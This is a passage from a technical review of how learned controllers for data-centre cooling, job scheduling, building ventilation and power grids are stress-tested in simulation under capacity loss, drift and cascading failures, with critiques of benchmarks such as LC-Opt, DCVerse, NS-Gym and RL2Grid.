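The policy can also determine which resource reaches its limit first. In *Delay and Throughput Analysis of Computation Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (2026), random routing brought the slower user devices close to saturation first, whereas two other routing methods made a nearby "edge" server the main bottleneck. Cutting the capacity of one machine may therefore affect one policy much more than another. Cutting each resource's capacity in turn gives a fairer comparison.

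### From Frontier to LC-Opt

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) turned an existing model of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system into a test bed for learned controllers. Frontier's coolant carries heat away from cabinets of servers, and further water loops take it to cooling towers outside. The original model comes from *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Maiterth and colleagues, 2024). Its inputs are the heat from each of the 25 cooling distribution units and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that evaporative cooling can reach. From these it calculates 317 quantities every 15 seconds.

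The construction of LC-Opt has four steps.

1. The user describes the cooling system in a structured text file. It lists the cabinets, heat exchangers, pumps, valves and towers, and states which of them a learned agent will control.
2. A program called AutoCSM converts the description into a physical model in Modelica, a language in which engineers write down equations and leave a compiler to work out how to solve them.
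3. The compiler packages the model as a *functional mock-up unit*, a file that other programs can run. It takes in heat loads, weather and control settings, advances the simulated plant, and returns temperatures and power use.
4. A Python wrapper gives this unit the Gymnasium interface, a standard format through which learning programs send actions and receive observations and rewards.

The basic equation for a group of server blades is, in its usual form,

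C × dT/dt = P − G(T − T_c)

where T is the blades' temperature, C their capacity to store heat, P the heat they produce, T_c the coolant's temperature, and G the rate at which heat passes into the coolant for each degree of difference. More flow raises G. If the supply of coolant hits a limit while P keeps rising, T has to rise too.

LC-Opt sets two control tasks. In one, an agent adjusts the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers, and its reward is the negative of the towers' power use. In the other, an agent controls each cabinet's coolant temperature, pump flow and valves, and its reward is the negative of the blades' temperatures. The valve openings in a cabinet must add up to 1, so giving more coolant to one group of blades takes it from another. This constraint is the closest LC-Opt comes to rationing. The cabinet agent's discount factor is only 0.80, so a reward 20 steps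 ahead keeps about 1% of its weight, and training gives the agent little incentive to prepare for a shortage that far ahead.

The baseline is a set of rules that Naug and colleagues adapted from Guideline 36, an industry standard for building controls that was not written for data centres. The rules raise the coolant temperature in steps of 0.1 °C while no cabinet needs more cooling, and lower it when cabinets signal that they are too hot. In a system with five cabinets and two towers, the rules kept the blades between 20 and 40 °C for 76.9% of the time, with the towers drawing 237 kW on average. The best learned controller kept them in that range for 95.6% of the time, with the towers drawing 207 kW. The controller's design and learning algorithm both made a large difference. A learned cabinet agent that could not move the valves kept the blades in range only 64.9% of the time, and the best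 design reached only 84.3% when trained with a different algorithm.

These percentages are a weak measure of safety because they count cold and hot blades alike and do not show how hot the blades got or for how long. Naug and colleagues give an example control step in which two of a cabinet's three blade groups are above the limit, at 42.3 and 40.9 °C. They also report that the best controller sometimes let a lightly loaded group run slightly warm because it sent the coolant elsewhere.

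None of the reported experiments deliberately reduced cooling capacity. The closest is a test of scale, in which the controller trained on five cabinets ran larger systems without further training. The table orders the results by the number of cabinets per tower.

| Cabinets | Towers | Cabinets per tower | In range, rules | In range, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 76.9% | 95.6% |
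| 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 71.9% | 96.3% |
| 25 | 4 | 6.3 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| 20 | 3 | 6.7 | 75.3% | 94.1% |
| 15 | 2 | 7.5 | 68.2% | 86.2% |

Both controllers did worst in the system with the most cabinets per tower. There the learned controller used about 2% more tower power than the rule-based one, though it used less in every other system. This looks like the start of a bottleneck, but the table isn't enough to confirm that or rule it out, because Naug and colleagues don't report whether the towers reached their maximum output, and the systems differ in size as well as in load per tower.

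### What the Frontier comparisons validate

Naug and colleagues describe their twin as validated against Frontier's operation, but the published validation is of the earlier cooling model and covers about 24 hours on 7 April 2024. For that day, Brewer and colleagues found that the model predicted the ratio of total energy to computing energy to within 1.4%, and that most other quantities matched well. The exception was the temperature of the coolant supplied to the cabinets, which fluctuated more in the model than in the real plant. This matters for LC-Opt because its cabinet agents control that temperature. Brewer and colleagues also replayed 183 days of records to study power and conversion losses, but did not report cooling accuracy for that run.

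LC-Opt then changed the model by adding valves for each group of blades, replacing the original controls, and including an adjustable heat term, which Naug and colleagues tuned to make the problem harder. Those changes are reasonable in a benchmark, but the 2024 comparison does not validate them. LC-Opt has no live data link either. Its default input is a file of heat and weather data from what Naug and colleagues call a cold day, but cooling towers are most likely to run short of capacity in hot, humid weather. The date in the file's name is 7 April 2024, the same as the validation day. Tests on physical hardware and in shadow mode, where the policy only logs its proposed actions, were planned but not yet done.

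Jadhav and Liu compared their separate model with a full year of Frontier records and found errors of only 2.0% to 2.7% in the temperature of the returning water. This agreement is little evidence that the model would be right with a pump out of service, because the comparison is close to circular. The dataset's heat figures were calculated from the measured water temperatures and flows, using a fixed heat capacity of 3,709 J/(kg·K). The model converts those heat figures back to a temperature using a heat capacity of 3,500 J/(kg·K), so its predicted temperature rise is always 3,709/3,500, or about 1.06, times the measured rise, however the plant was running. Jadhav and Liu noticed the circularity and chose a different constant to avoid it, but the change only adds a fixed 6% error to the rise.

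### DCVerse's simulated saving

Zhang and colleagues calibrated the DCVerse twin against historical data from a working data centre. The average errors were small.

| Quantity | Average error |
|---|---|
| Chilled water return temperature | 0.50% |
| Return air temperature | 0.97% |
| Chiller power | 1.11% |
| Cooling load | 1.58% |
| Total cooling plant power | 1.86% |
| Chilled water pump power | 2.89% |

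They then trained many candidate policies in the twin. Before choosing one, they discarded those that had trained poorly, used too much energy, or broke the limits on temperature (18 to 27 °C at the servers' air inlets) and relative humidity (30% to 60%). The best policy that controlled only the air handlers used 3.08% less energy than a conventional set of rules, and the best policy that also controlled the chilled water temperature used 4.09% less. Neither broke the limits during the evaluation.

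The 4.09% saving is simulated, because the policies in the case study controlled a digital twin of the data centre, although the abstract describes this as validation on a real-world data centre cooling system. The absence of breaches is also simulated, and it is partly due to selection, because tests on the same twin had already eliminated the candidates that broke the limits.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving the real plant would achieve. The twin's average error in plant power, 1.86%, is almost half the size of the saving. Some of that error should cancel, since the rules and the learned policies were tested on the same twin. But the learned policies used less airflow than the rules, and the better one also used colder water, which moved the plant away from its usual operation, where calibration data are most plentiful. The better policy saved about one percentage point more because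 its reduction in pump power outweighed its increase in chiller power, and the twin predicted pump power least accurately.

The case study supports the claim that the policies save energy in a well-calibrated model under ordinary conditions. It did not include a failed chiller or any other cut in capacity. As the queue example shows, an error of 1% or 2% that is harmless under ordinary conditions could decide the outcome when the plant is close to its limit.

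### Learned schedulers with fewer machines and less bandwidth

Researchers have tested schedulers more directly, usually by giving several of them comparable work and then making the machines or the network progressively less reliable. When every scheduler faces the same jobs and failures, differences in results come from the schedulers, so the experiment can show which one's performance drops first under the stated limits. It cannot show when a real system would fail, because that also depends on arrival patterns, repair times and capacities, which the experimenters chose.

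*REACH* (2025) tests a learned scheduler that assigns tasks to a varied pool of graphics processors. In one experiment, processors dropped out at up to 16 times the original rate, and all the schedulers completed fewer tasks as the rate rose. At the highest rate, REACH completed about 40% of tasks, and the baselines completed less than 30%. In another experiment, network congestion increased instead. REACH's completion rate stayed at about 50%, while the baselines had lower and more variable completion rates.

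REACH also met more than 95% of deadlines at every dropout rate. This cannot be a share of all tasks, since only about 40% were finished at the highest rate. If it is a share of completed tasks, about 38% of all tasks finished on time at that rate. That is still better than the baselines, which completed less than 30% of tasks, on time or late, but it is much less reassuring to an operator than 95%.

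The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *TFR-GNN* (2026) compares a learned scheduler with HEFT, a standard hand-written method, as machine failures become more frequent. The two perform identically when there are no failures, because the learned scheduler is designed to fall back on HEFT. R-HEFT, a modified version of HEFT, finished the work 5% to 13% sooner than plain HEFT at every failure level above zero. A learned scheduler could beat plain HEFT under failures and still be worse than a simpler alternative. *TFR-GNN* averages over 40 failure traces and four applications, which makes its comparison less dependent on any single sequence of failures.

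These experiments treat the loss of machines or bandwidth separately from cooling. *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies, Incentive Structures and their Impact* (2025) describes a way to combine them. It adds job scheduling to the Frontier framework of Brewer and colleagues, so that a scheduler's decisions change the simulated power use and cooling. Its developers used it to study a dip in power caused by scheduling and to run schedulers guided by machine learning. A tester could also cut the simulated cooling and see whether a scheduler reduces the load in time.

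Results also depend on whether the scheduler was trained on the shortage beforehand. *Fair Comparison of Scheduling Algorithms on Heterogeneous Edge Clusters* (2026) tests six controllers under four patterns of demand: a gradual rise, short bursts, a constant overload, and a load that rises and falls about once a minute. The learned controller trained separately on each combination of cluster and pattern before the test. Its developers point out that its scores under heavy load therefore do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar overload.

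## Simulation experiments with drifting conditions

The simulated shortages above reduce capacity but leave the rest of the system behaving as it did in training. A real server room also changes slowly over years, so a policy that performed well at first may be relying on outdated assumptions two years later.

### What can drift

Drift can affect the outside inputs (new hardware), the system's own dynamics (a dirty heat exchanger) or the sensors (an ageing thermometer). The fit between the twin and the room also drifts when nobody copies such a change from the room into the twin. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, add that the effect of an action can change, and so can the goal, for instance if an operator tightens the temperature limit.

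Testers need to distinguish sensor drift from real changes in the equipment because the two require different repairs. If a thermometer starts to read 1 °C low and engineers refit the twin to its readings, the twin will match the records again, but only because it overestimates the cooling the chillers provide. Every later stress test on that twin will then be too optimistic.

### A transition rule that changes with time

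Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, a toolkit for testing policies in changing environments, write the problem as an ordinary decision process with one addition:

P(s′ | s, a, θₜ), where θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, t)

The first expression is the probability of moving to state s′ from state s after action a. It depends on parameters θ, which the function f changes over time. In the server room, θ could be the rate at which heat passes into the coolant per degree of temperature difference between the servers and the coolant. Under a steady load, this difference settles at a value inversely proportional to the rate. If it is normally 8 °C and dirt cuts the rate by 20%, it will rise to 10 °C. Drift in the inputs or the sensors works the same way, except that θ is in the rule that generates the weather or the rule that turns the state into readings.

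Testers usually choose f from four schedules.

| Schedule | Rule | Example in a server room | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | θ jumps to a new value and stays there | A pump fails | Detection and recovery |
| Ramp | θₜ = θ₀ + kt | A filter clogs | Keeping up with a moving target |
| Cycle | θₜ = θ₀ + A sin(ωt) | The seasons | Reusing what the policy learned last time |
| Random walk | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + random step | A sensor's offset wanders | Coping with errors that have no trend |

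The type of drift simulated can change which policy does best. A policy that discards old data quickly will do well after a sudden change, but under seasonal drift it has to relearn summer every year. *DARLING* (2026) therefore runs the same navigation tasks under two schedules, one in which rewards switch at random moments and one in which they change linearly over the whole run.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures total drift with a *variation budget*, which limits the summed size of all the changes. This total alone does not show how hard a test was, because one jump of ten units uses the same budget as ten steps of one unit, and a cycle can use a large budget and end where it started.

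### Why old data can make a model confidently wrong

Iten and colleagues also explain why drift is hard to detect from a fitted model alone. Suppose the servers ran 8 °C above the coolant for 90 days and 10 °C above it for the last 10, with measurement noise of 1 °C a day. The average over all 100 days is 8.2 °C, which is 1.8 °C below the current difference despite a standard error of about 0.1 °C. Averaging only the last 10 days gives about 10 °C, with a standard error of about 0.3 °C. The pessimistic models described earlier would not help here, because they penalise unfamiliar states, and these states are familiar but their consequences have changed.

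Throwing away old data has a cost too. Iten and colleagues measure it with *dynamic regret*, the total shortfall against a comparison policy that is the best possible one for each episode's conditions. For a learner that keeps only the last w episodes, they prove a bound that grows, apart from constants and logarithms, like

N√(γ³/w) + γw^(3/2)P

where N is the number of episodes, P the variation budget, and γ a measure of how complicated the dynamics are to learn. A longer window generally shrinks the first term, because the model has more data, and enlarges the second, because more of the data are out of date.

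The researchers compared learners that discard old data with one that keeps everything, using simulated tasks in which the motors gradually weakened. While conditions were constant, they all did about equally well. Once the motors began to weaken, the learner that kept everything accumulated much more regret, and the learners ranked the same way in a trial on a model car. But the researchers tuned the window length, which sets how much recent data a learner uses, for these tasks. An operator who does not know how fast a plant is ageing would have to guess it.

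### A building with faulty sensors

The most carefully controlled of these experiments concerns sensor drift. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulates carbon dioxide in 20 zones of four buildings at 15-minute intervals over 30 days. The simulator, which Saad Saoud calls a twin, is entirely synthetic, with no data link to a real building and no calibration against one.

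People in a zone raise the carbon dioxide level and ventilation lowers it. At each step the level moves about 28% of the way towards the value at which the two would balance. The controller increases ventilation by 80% whenever the last reading was at least 1,000 parts per million (ppm). The simulator stores the true level separately from the reading, which is the true level plus random-walk drift and noise. Some readings are missing.

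This separation allows for an *oracle*, a controller that receives the true level, which is impossible in a real building. The oracle follows the same 1,000 ppm rule and has the same 15-minute delay as the ordinary controller, so any difference between the two comes from the sensors.

Every policy also faces the same occupancy, weather, drift and noise in each run. Statisticians call this method *common random numbers*. It works because of the formula for the variance of a difference:

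Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

If each policy's score has a variance of 1 from run to run, the difference between two policies tested on separate random draws has a variance of 2. If sharing the draws gives their scores a correlation of 0.99, that variance falls to 0.02, and the tester needs only a hundredth as many runs for the same precision. Each draw must stay matched to the same event under both policies. If one policy takes an extra action that uses up a random number, all the later draws shift and the policies no longer face the same simulated conditions. Saad Saoud ran an automated check for this problem.

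The table gives averages over 100 runs with normal drift.

| Controller | Time above 1,000 ppm | Energy per 15 minutes (kWh) | Comfort score (0–100) | Decisions that differ from the oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 3.188 | 73.3 | 41.3% |
| Oracle | 41.3% | 3.588 | 84.3 | 0% |
| Latest reading | 41.3% | 3.588 | 84.3 | 2.59% |
| Median of last three readings | 41.2% | 3.586 | 84.2 | 6.31% |

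At eight times the normal drift, the controller that used the latest reading disagreed with the oracle on 7.00% of decisions. The time above 1,000 ppm changed by 0.2 percentage points, energy use rose by 0.3%, and comfort fell by less than 0.1 points. Without drift, the controller disagreed on 1.21% of decisions, so noise and missing readings account for almost half of the disagreement at normal drift.

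The median filter, intended to make the controller more robust, more than doubled the disagreement. When the level rises or falls steadily, the median of the last three readings is the middle one, which is 15 minutes older than the latest, so the controller is late in switching the ventilation both on and off. A more elaborate "fault-aware" controller contained the same filter and had the same 6.31% disagreement. Without the filter, its other safeguards barely changed the disagreement.

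Saad Saoud then tested three policies under 16 conditions, combining four levels of drift, up to four times normal, with four rates of missing data, up to 20%. This makes 48 combinations, the number given in the body and conclusion, so the abstract's figure of 8 is evidently an error. None of the combinations crossed the limits that Saad Saoud had set beforehand, which were 10% disagreement, a change of 2 percentage points in the time above 1,000 ppm, and a loss of 1 comfort point. The 2-point limit is loose, because control with perfect readings improves on no control by only 7 points. But the measured changes were well within it, so a stricter limit would probably have given the same result.

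These results are weak evidence about harder control tasks, because errors do little harm in this one. The air responds slowly, so a single wrong decision has little effect. Even with the oracle, the level is above 1,000 ppm 41% of the time, and for much of that time it is probably too high for a sensor error to change the decision. The drift is also equally likely to be upward or downward, so unnecessary boosts and missed ones roughly cancel. Saad Saoud did not test a persistent bias, but notes that it might be more harmful.

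Averages can also hide a poorly ventilated zone. If normal drift has a standard deviation of 6 ppm after one day, eight times that drift has a standard deviation of about 260 ppm after 30 days. By then, about one sensor in six would read at least 260 ppm low, and its zone would get no extra air until the true level passed 1,260 ppm.

Comparing a controller with an oracle also doesn't reveal harm that affects both. In another test, Saad Saoud raised occupancy by 25% and the outdoor temperature by 5 °C. The time above 1,000 ppm rose to 46.4% for both the oracle and the ordinary controller, so the gap between them stayed close to zero even though the air got worse. Testers should report each controller's outcomes as well as the gap.

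### Retraining in the twin after a change

Saad Saoud's controllers never learn, but *TwinLoop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin to retrain policies after conditions change. Its simulated cars can process computing tasks on board or send them to one of 16 roadside servers. Each car has its own policy and keeps learning as it drives. After a change, the twin copies the current state of the cars, servers and policies. It trains the policies for 500 simulated seconds, exploring widely at first, and sends them back to the cars. The twin runs about 25 times faster than the simulation it copies, so training takes about 20 seconds.

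The test has three phases of 1,000 seconds. In phase 1, the number of cars rises from 45 to 65 and the tasks become heavier. In phase 2, half the servers lose 50% to 70% of their speed and tasks arrive 20% more often. In phase 3, the servers recover and most tasks are light. One baseline assigns tasks at random, and another learns online without a twin. A fixed policy uses the final weights from that online run. The table gives task completion times in seconds.

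| Method | Phase 1, mean | Phase 2, mean | Phase 2, 99th percentile | Phase 3, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 113.7 | 1,141.3 | 4,571.6 | 558.4 |
| Fixed policy | 27.0 | 37.0 | 133.1 | 5.7 |
| Online learning only | 18.3 | 11.9 | 66.9 | 4.2 |
| Twin, once per phase | 10.2 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 4.5 |
| Twin, twice per phase | 8.3 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 4.4 |
| Twin, four times per phase | 9.7 | 12.2 | 45.5 | 4.7 |

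Retraining once per phase cut the mean by 44% in phase 1 and by 11% in phase 2. The phase 1 result is much more convincing, since a difference of 11% could be luck. During the warm-up, before the first change, the methods that learn online should have performed alike, yet their means ranged from 6.3 to 7.1 seconds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried seven versions of twin training, including some with less training or with several scenarios. All seven beat online learning in phase 1, but three had a worse mean in phase 2. The slowest tasks in phase 2 improved more consistently, with six of the seven versions reducing the 99th percentile by at least 30%.

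The fixed policy is a weak baseline because it was last trained on the light tasks of phase 3. A fixed policy trained on a mixture of all the conditions would have been a fairer comparison. The "physical" system is also a simulation and uses the same traffic simulator as the twin, so the experiment doesn't test whether the policies transfer from simulation to reality. The experiment also assumes that the twin gets a perfect snapshot of the system, and it leaves automatic detection of changes for future work. The results suggest that retraining in a twin can speed up recovery if the twin is accurate and there is a signal to start retraining.

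### Do adaptive policies beat fixed ones?

Keplinger and colleagues compared six algorithms in several small environments, including Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. A move initially goes in the intended direction 70% of the time, but the experimenters changed this probability after the first move without notifying the algorithms. The table compares the success rates of three algorithms: DDQN, a network that did not learn after training; ADA-MCTS, which learns about the new conditions as it plays; and RATS, which plans for the worst plausible change.

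| Moves in the intended direction after the change | DDQN (fixed) | ADA-MCTS (adaptive) | RATS (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 49% | 97% |
| 60% | 66% | 56% | 88% |
| 40% | 22% | 67% | 60% |

The adaptive method clearly beat the fixed network only when the ice became much more slippery, and it did far worse when the ice became less slippery. ADA-MCTS also did better as conditions got worse, which is odd, so its results should be replicated before anyone relies on them. RATS, which plans cautiously, did well throughout the ice tests, but caution does not work in every setting. In Bridge, a game with a narrow crossing, its average score after the largest change was −0.98, where −1 means it fell every time.

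*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, mostly for simulated robots, in which testers can disturb the observations, actions or environment. The performance of standard learned policies fell quickly as noise increased, especially if they had been trained without any. This is evidence about noise more than drift, because random noise drawn fresh at every step doesn't accumulate. In a closer test of drift, gravity swung between about one and two times its normal strength. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did significantly worse in this test than under constant conditions.

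Exposure to disturbances in training may not be enough either. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026), policies trained on varied dynamics recovered more slowly than a controller that corrected itself during operation. The controller's developers made that comparison. Together, the benchmarks do not support a general preference for adaptive policies. Adaptation helps most when the change is large and lasts long enough for the policy to learn from it.

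### Notice, adaptation and recovery

A test result means little unless the tester states whether the policy is notified of the change. NS-Gym can give a policy no notice, a signal that something has changed, the size of the change, or an up-to-date model. After the largest change in Bridge, the up-to-date model raised RATS's score from −0.98 to 0.34. Notice can also reduce performance. In Frozen Lake with the less slippery ice, DDQN's success rate fell from 91% without notice or retraining to 53% when it received notice and had 0.4 seconds to retrain.

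In a real plant, a monitor has to detect changes in conditions, and some changes don't show up in its data. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers changes that don't affect the system's behaviour under the current policy. If a backup chiller breaks while the policy isn't using it, the logs look normal until the chiller is needed. Finding the fault before then requires deliberately running the chiller. A simulation test that notifies the policy of such a fault at once therefore assumes a better monitor than the plant has.

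The tester also has to define "fixed", because a network whose weights never change can still adapt if its input includes recent events. Run and Ding recommend running such a policy twice, once with recent data alone and once with the same data plus convincing but outdated data. The drop in performance measures how much the outdated data misleads the policy. Everything else should be identical in the two runs, as with common random numbers.

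An average score over the whole run can hide a failure. Suppose conditions change after 900 of 1,000 steps. A policy that scores 100 before the change and 0 afterwards averages 90, so it ranks above one that scores 85 throughout. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates performance immediately after the change, before any new learning, from performance during later adaptation. It measures recovery time from the change until performance first reaches a target after its lowest point.

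If a plant permanently loses a fifth of its cooling, even the best policy may never regain the old performance, and every policy would then miss a recovery target based on that level. Run and Ding instead measure the time until a policy comes close to an oracle's performance under the new conditions. This is fairer but requires knowing what the best policy could achieve. Iten and colleagues estimated this by training a separate policy to convergence at each of several fixed motor strengths, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely in a plant.

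The recovery threshold can also change the ranking. In the weakened-motor tests in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, some rival methods regained half of their lost performance sooner, but the self-correcting controller performed better over the whole recovery period and at the end. Recovery time also doesn't measure how severe the disruption was. A policy that lets a server room reach 35 °C for ten minutes has a better recovery time than one that holds it at 28 °C for an hour, even though the higher temperature may have shut down the servers.

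## Simulation experiments with cascading failures

A policy has days or months to respond to most drift, but it may have only minutes to respond to a cascade, because each failure adds load to the equipment that still works.

### Three lines and one load

Suppose three identical power lines run side by side to a town that uses 120 units of power. Each line is rated for 50 and carries 40. If a tree falls on one line and it disconnects, or *trips*, the other two must carry 60 each, 20% more than their rating. Protective relays allow the overload briefly and then trip both lines, and the town loses power.

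An operator can prevent this by *load shedding*, which means disconnecting some customers on purpose. Shedding 20 units leaves 100, which puts each remaining line exactly at its rating. If one of the two overloaded lines trips before the operator acts, the last line carries all 120 units and the operator has to shed 70 instead of 20.

Before the tree falls, every line is at 80% of its rating, so nothing looks wrong. A set of n identical lines with rating c can survive the loss of one only if the total load is at most (n − 1)c, which is 100 here. Raising the load from 99 to 101 is therefore enough for the fallen tree to black out the town unless someone acts. Because the threshold is this sharp, a small error in a twin can reverse the result of a test. If the twin puts the ratings at 50 but hot weather has lowered the real ones to 48, a policy that sheds exactly 20 units passes in the twin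 and blacks out the real town.

### What a grid simulator adds

Real lines seldom share a load equally. For a line with no resistance, the power that flows from one end to the other is

P = (V₁V₂/x) sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, θ₁ and θ₂ are the phases of the alternating current there, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Parallel lines have the same voltages and phases at their ends, so the power divides between them in inverse proportion to x.

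Suppose the three lines have reactances of 1, 1 and 2. They carry 48, 48 and 24 units, all within their ratings. If one of the busier lines trips, the other two carry 80 and 40. The busier of these takes two thirds of the load, so the operator has to shed 45 units to bring the load down to 75. Shedding 20 units is no longer enough, but a simulator that only added up capacities would stop there because the two lines have a combined rating of 100.

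*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that a grid operator cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. When a line disconnects, its power spreads over the remaining lines and may overload some of them.

A grid simulator also needs realistic time limits. A *protection delay* sets how long an overload can last before a line trips. A *cooldown* keeps a tripped line out of service for a while and limits how often the policy can switch the same equipment. Ramp limits restrict how quickly generators can change their output.

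These limits interact. In the example with three identical lines, suppose the two overloaded lines trip after ten minutes and the town has a small power station. If the station can add 5 units every five minutes, the lines still carry 55 each after ten minutes and trip. If it can add 10 units every five minutes, they carry 50 each and hold. In this case, whether the town keeps its power depends only on the station's ramp limit.

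### Grid2Op and RL2Grid

Grid2Op is an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. It includes the alternating-current power-flow equations and all the limits above. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) used it, with advice from grid operators, to build *RL2Grid*, a benchmark for learned policies. Its demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic, and no live data link connects it to a real grid, so it is not a digital twin.

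RL2Grid has seven base grids, with 14, 36 or 118 substations, and 39 tasks. Each episode simulates a month in about 8,000 five-minute steps. In 32 of the tasks, the policy changes the grid's *topology*, meaning which pieces of equipment connect to which. It can disconnect or reconnect a line, or split the equipment at a substation into two separate groups. Such switching costs almost nothing, but there are many options. A substation with seven connected items has 55 possible configurations, and some substations have more than 65,000. In the other seven tasks, the policy adjusts generator output, which costs money.

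Planned maintenance takes lines out of service at times given to the policy in advance. On four of the grids, a part of the simulator called the *opponent* also disconnects a random line without warning. Any line that then stays overloaded for more than two steps also trips, which allows a cascade to develop.

An episode ends as soon as any demand goes unmet or part of the grid separates from the rest. Shedding 20 units, which saved the town in the three-line example, would therefore end the episode just as a total blackout would. RL2Grid can test whether a policy prevents a cascade, but not whether it limits the damage once some loss is unavoidable.

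### How the learned policies scored

Marchesini and colleagues measured how much of the month each policy kept the grid running. They tested three standard learning algorithms on topology tasks, first alone and then with one of two rules based on what operators do. Under the idle rule, the policy acts only when a line is above 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule keeps this condition, but when all lines are below 95%, the controller returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time.

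The table gives results for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that performed best of the three on the smallest grid. The researchers limited the policy to the 50 actions that had kept the grid running longest in earlier simulations.

| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and opponent | 6% | 17% | 29% |
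| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, opponent and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the larger grids even the best combination failed after about eight or nine days, and PPO alone failed after one or two. The rules improved the score in 23 of 24 comparisons across the three algorithms. Policies that adjusted generators instead of topology did badly everywhere, and the best lasted a quarter of the month.

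How much the learned part contributes to the better scores is unclear, because the tables have no result for a controller that never acts and the idle rule keeps the policy inactive most of the time. The effect of the opponent is also unclear. With the recovery rule, PPO lasted longer on the 118-substation grid with an opponent than on the one without, but the two grids also differ in their batteries and loads.

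The training set-up probably limited the policies' performance. Marchesini and colleagues stopped each run after 48 hours of computing, and they report that some algorithms did worse than expected. They also used a discount factor of 0.9, so a penalty four hours ahead keeps only 0.6% of its weight, even though the score depends on lasting a month.

Safety constraints made the results worse. Marchesini and colleagues tried a version of PPO that adds a growing penalty whenever the policy breaks a limit. One set of tasks penalises unmet demand and separated sections of grid, and another penalises overloaded and tripped lines. Even on the 14-substation grid, the constrained policies controlled the grid poorly, often exceeded their limits and had more severe overloads than unconstrained policies. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the added constraints made it harder to learn anything useful.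 The limit for unmet demand is zero in the main text but 50 in the appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the limits in the code.

### Competitions and later results

The two operator rules draw on experience from the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which RTE started in 2019 to encourage research on learned grid control. The 2019 contest was a small "sandbox". Two followed in 2020, one to test whether the task was feasible and one on sustainability. The 2021 contest was about trust, and those of 2022 and 2023 were about carbon neutrality, according to the history by van der Sar and colleagues. Each contest used different data, and entrants chose their own inputs and actions, so winners from different years are hard to compare. RL2Grid aims to make such comparisons easier.

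Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, note that the successful entries usually supplemented learning by shortening the list of actions beforehand, trying out candidate actions in the simulator before choosing one, or breaking the task into stages. Trying out actions first is sensible, but it gives a policy an advantage in the test because the simulator that screens the actions uses the same equations as the one that scores them. In a real control room, the model always differs somewhat from the grid.

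Dogoulis and Cordy's policy acts only when a line is close to its limit. A neural network predicts how heavily the most loaded line would be loaded after each possible action, and the policy chooses among the most promising actions. They tested it on five unseen weeks of 2,017 steps each.

On a 14-substation grid, the policy survived every week, but so did an exhaustive search that simulated each action one step ahead. On a 36-substation grid with maintenance and no opponent, the policy lasted 1,774 steps on average, compared with 1,391 for plain PPO. It earned about 95% of the exhaustive search's reward in one two-hundredth of the time. That speed matters little here because the search needed only 0.18 seconds of the five minutes available.

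The hardest test used a 118-substation grid where the opponent could disconnect up to three lines at a time. Plain PPO survived for 113 steps (about nine hours), the new policy for 435 (about a day and a half), and an adapted version of a 2023 competition winner for 718 (about two and a half days). No method came close to surviving a full week. The comparison slightly disadvantages the new policy, which made only one change per step where the rules allowed several. The test also covered only five weeks, which is a small sample.

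A test that includes line failures may still not test cascades. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) describes simulations of a 14-substation grid that started with one to five lines out, carried 25% more load, and faced an opponent that attacked at every step. With no controller, the average survival score fell from 70.2 with one line out to 0.9 with five, but with the learned policy it rose from 95.1 to 99.1. A grid should not become easier to run as it loses more lines, so this pattern needs an explanation before anyone relies on the scores. Peter and Korkali also report that cascades were exceedingly rare because the attacks often brought the grid down in a single step, which is too fast for a policy to interrupt.

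### Which failures the simulator can produce

Van der Sar and colleagues write that grid operators must always keep lines within their thermal limits, keep voltage within a safe range, and balance generation with demand. RL2Grid represents the thermal limits much better than it represents voltage.

| Mechanism | Treatment in RL2Grid |
|---|---|
| Overloaded lines trip and overload others | Included, with a delay of two steps |
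| Part of the grid separates from the rest | Ends the episode |
| Voltage collapse | Appears only as a power flow with no solution |
| Overvoltage | No rule trips equipment because of it |
| Oscillations lasting seconds | Absent |
| Partial blackout and recovery | Absent |

In a *voltage collapse*, the grid can no longer deliver the power that customers demand, even if no line exceeds its thermal rating. For a simple load at the end of a line without resistance, the most power the line can deliver is

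maximum power = E²/(2x)

where E is the voltage at the supply end and x the reactance. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a reactance of 1, supply a load of 0.6 from a source with E = 1. Together they have a reactance of 0.5 and can deliver up to 1, and the voltage at the load is a healthy 0.95. If one line trips, the other can deliver at most 0.5. Its thermal rating might be 0.7, so a check for overloads would find nothing wrong, but the load of 0.6 is out of reach.

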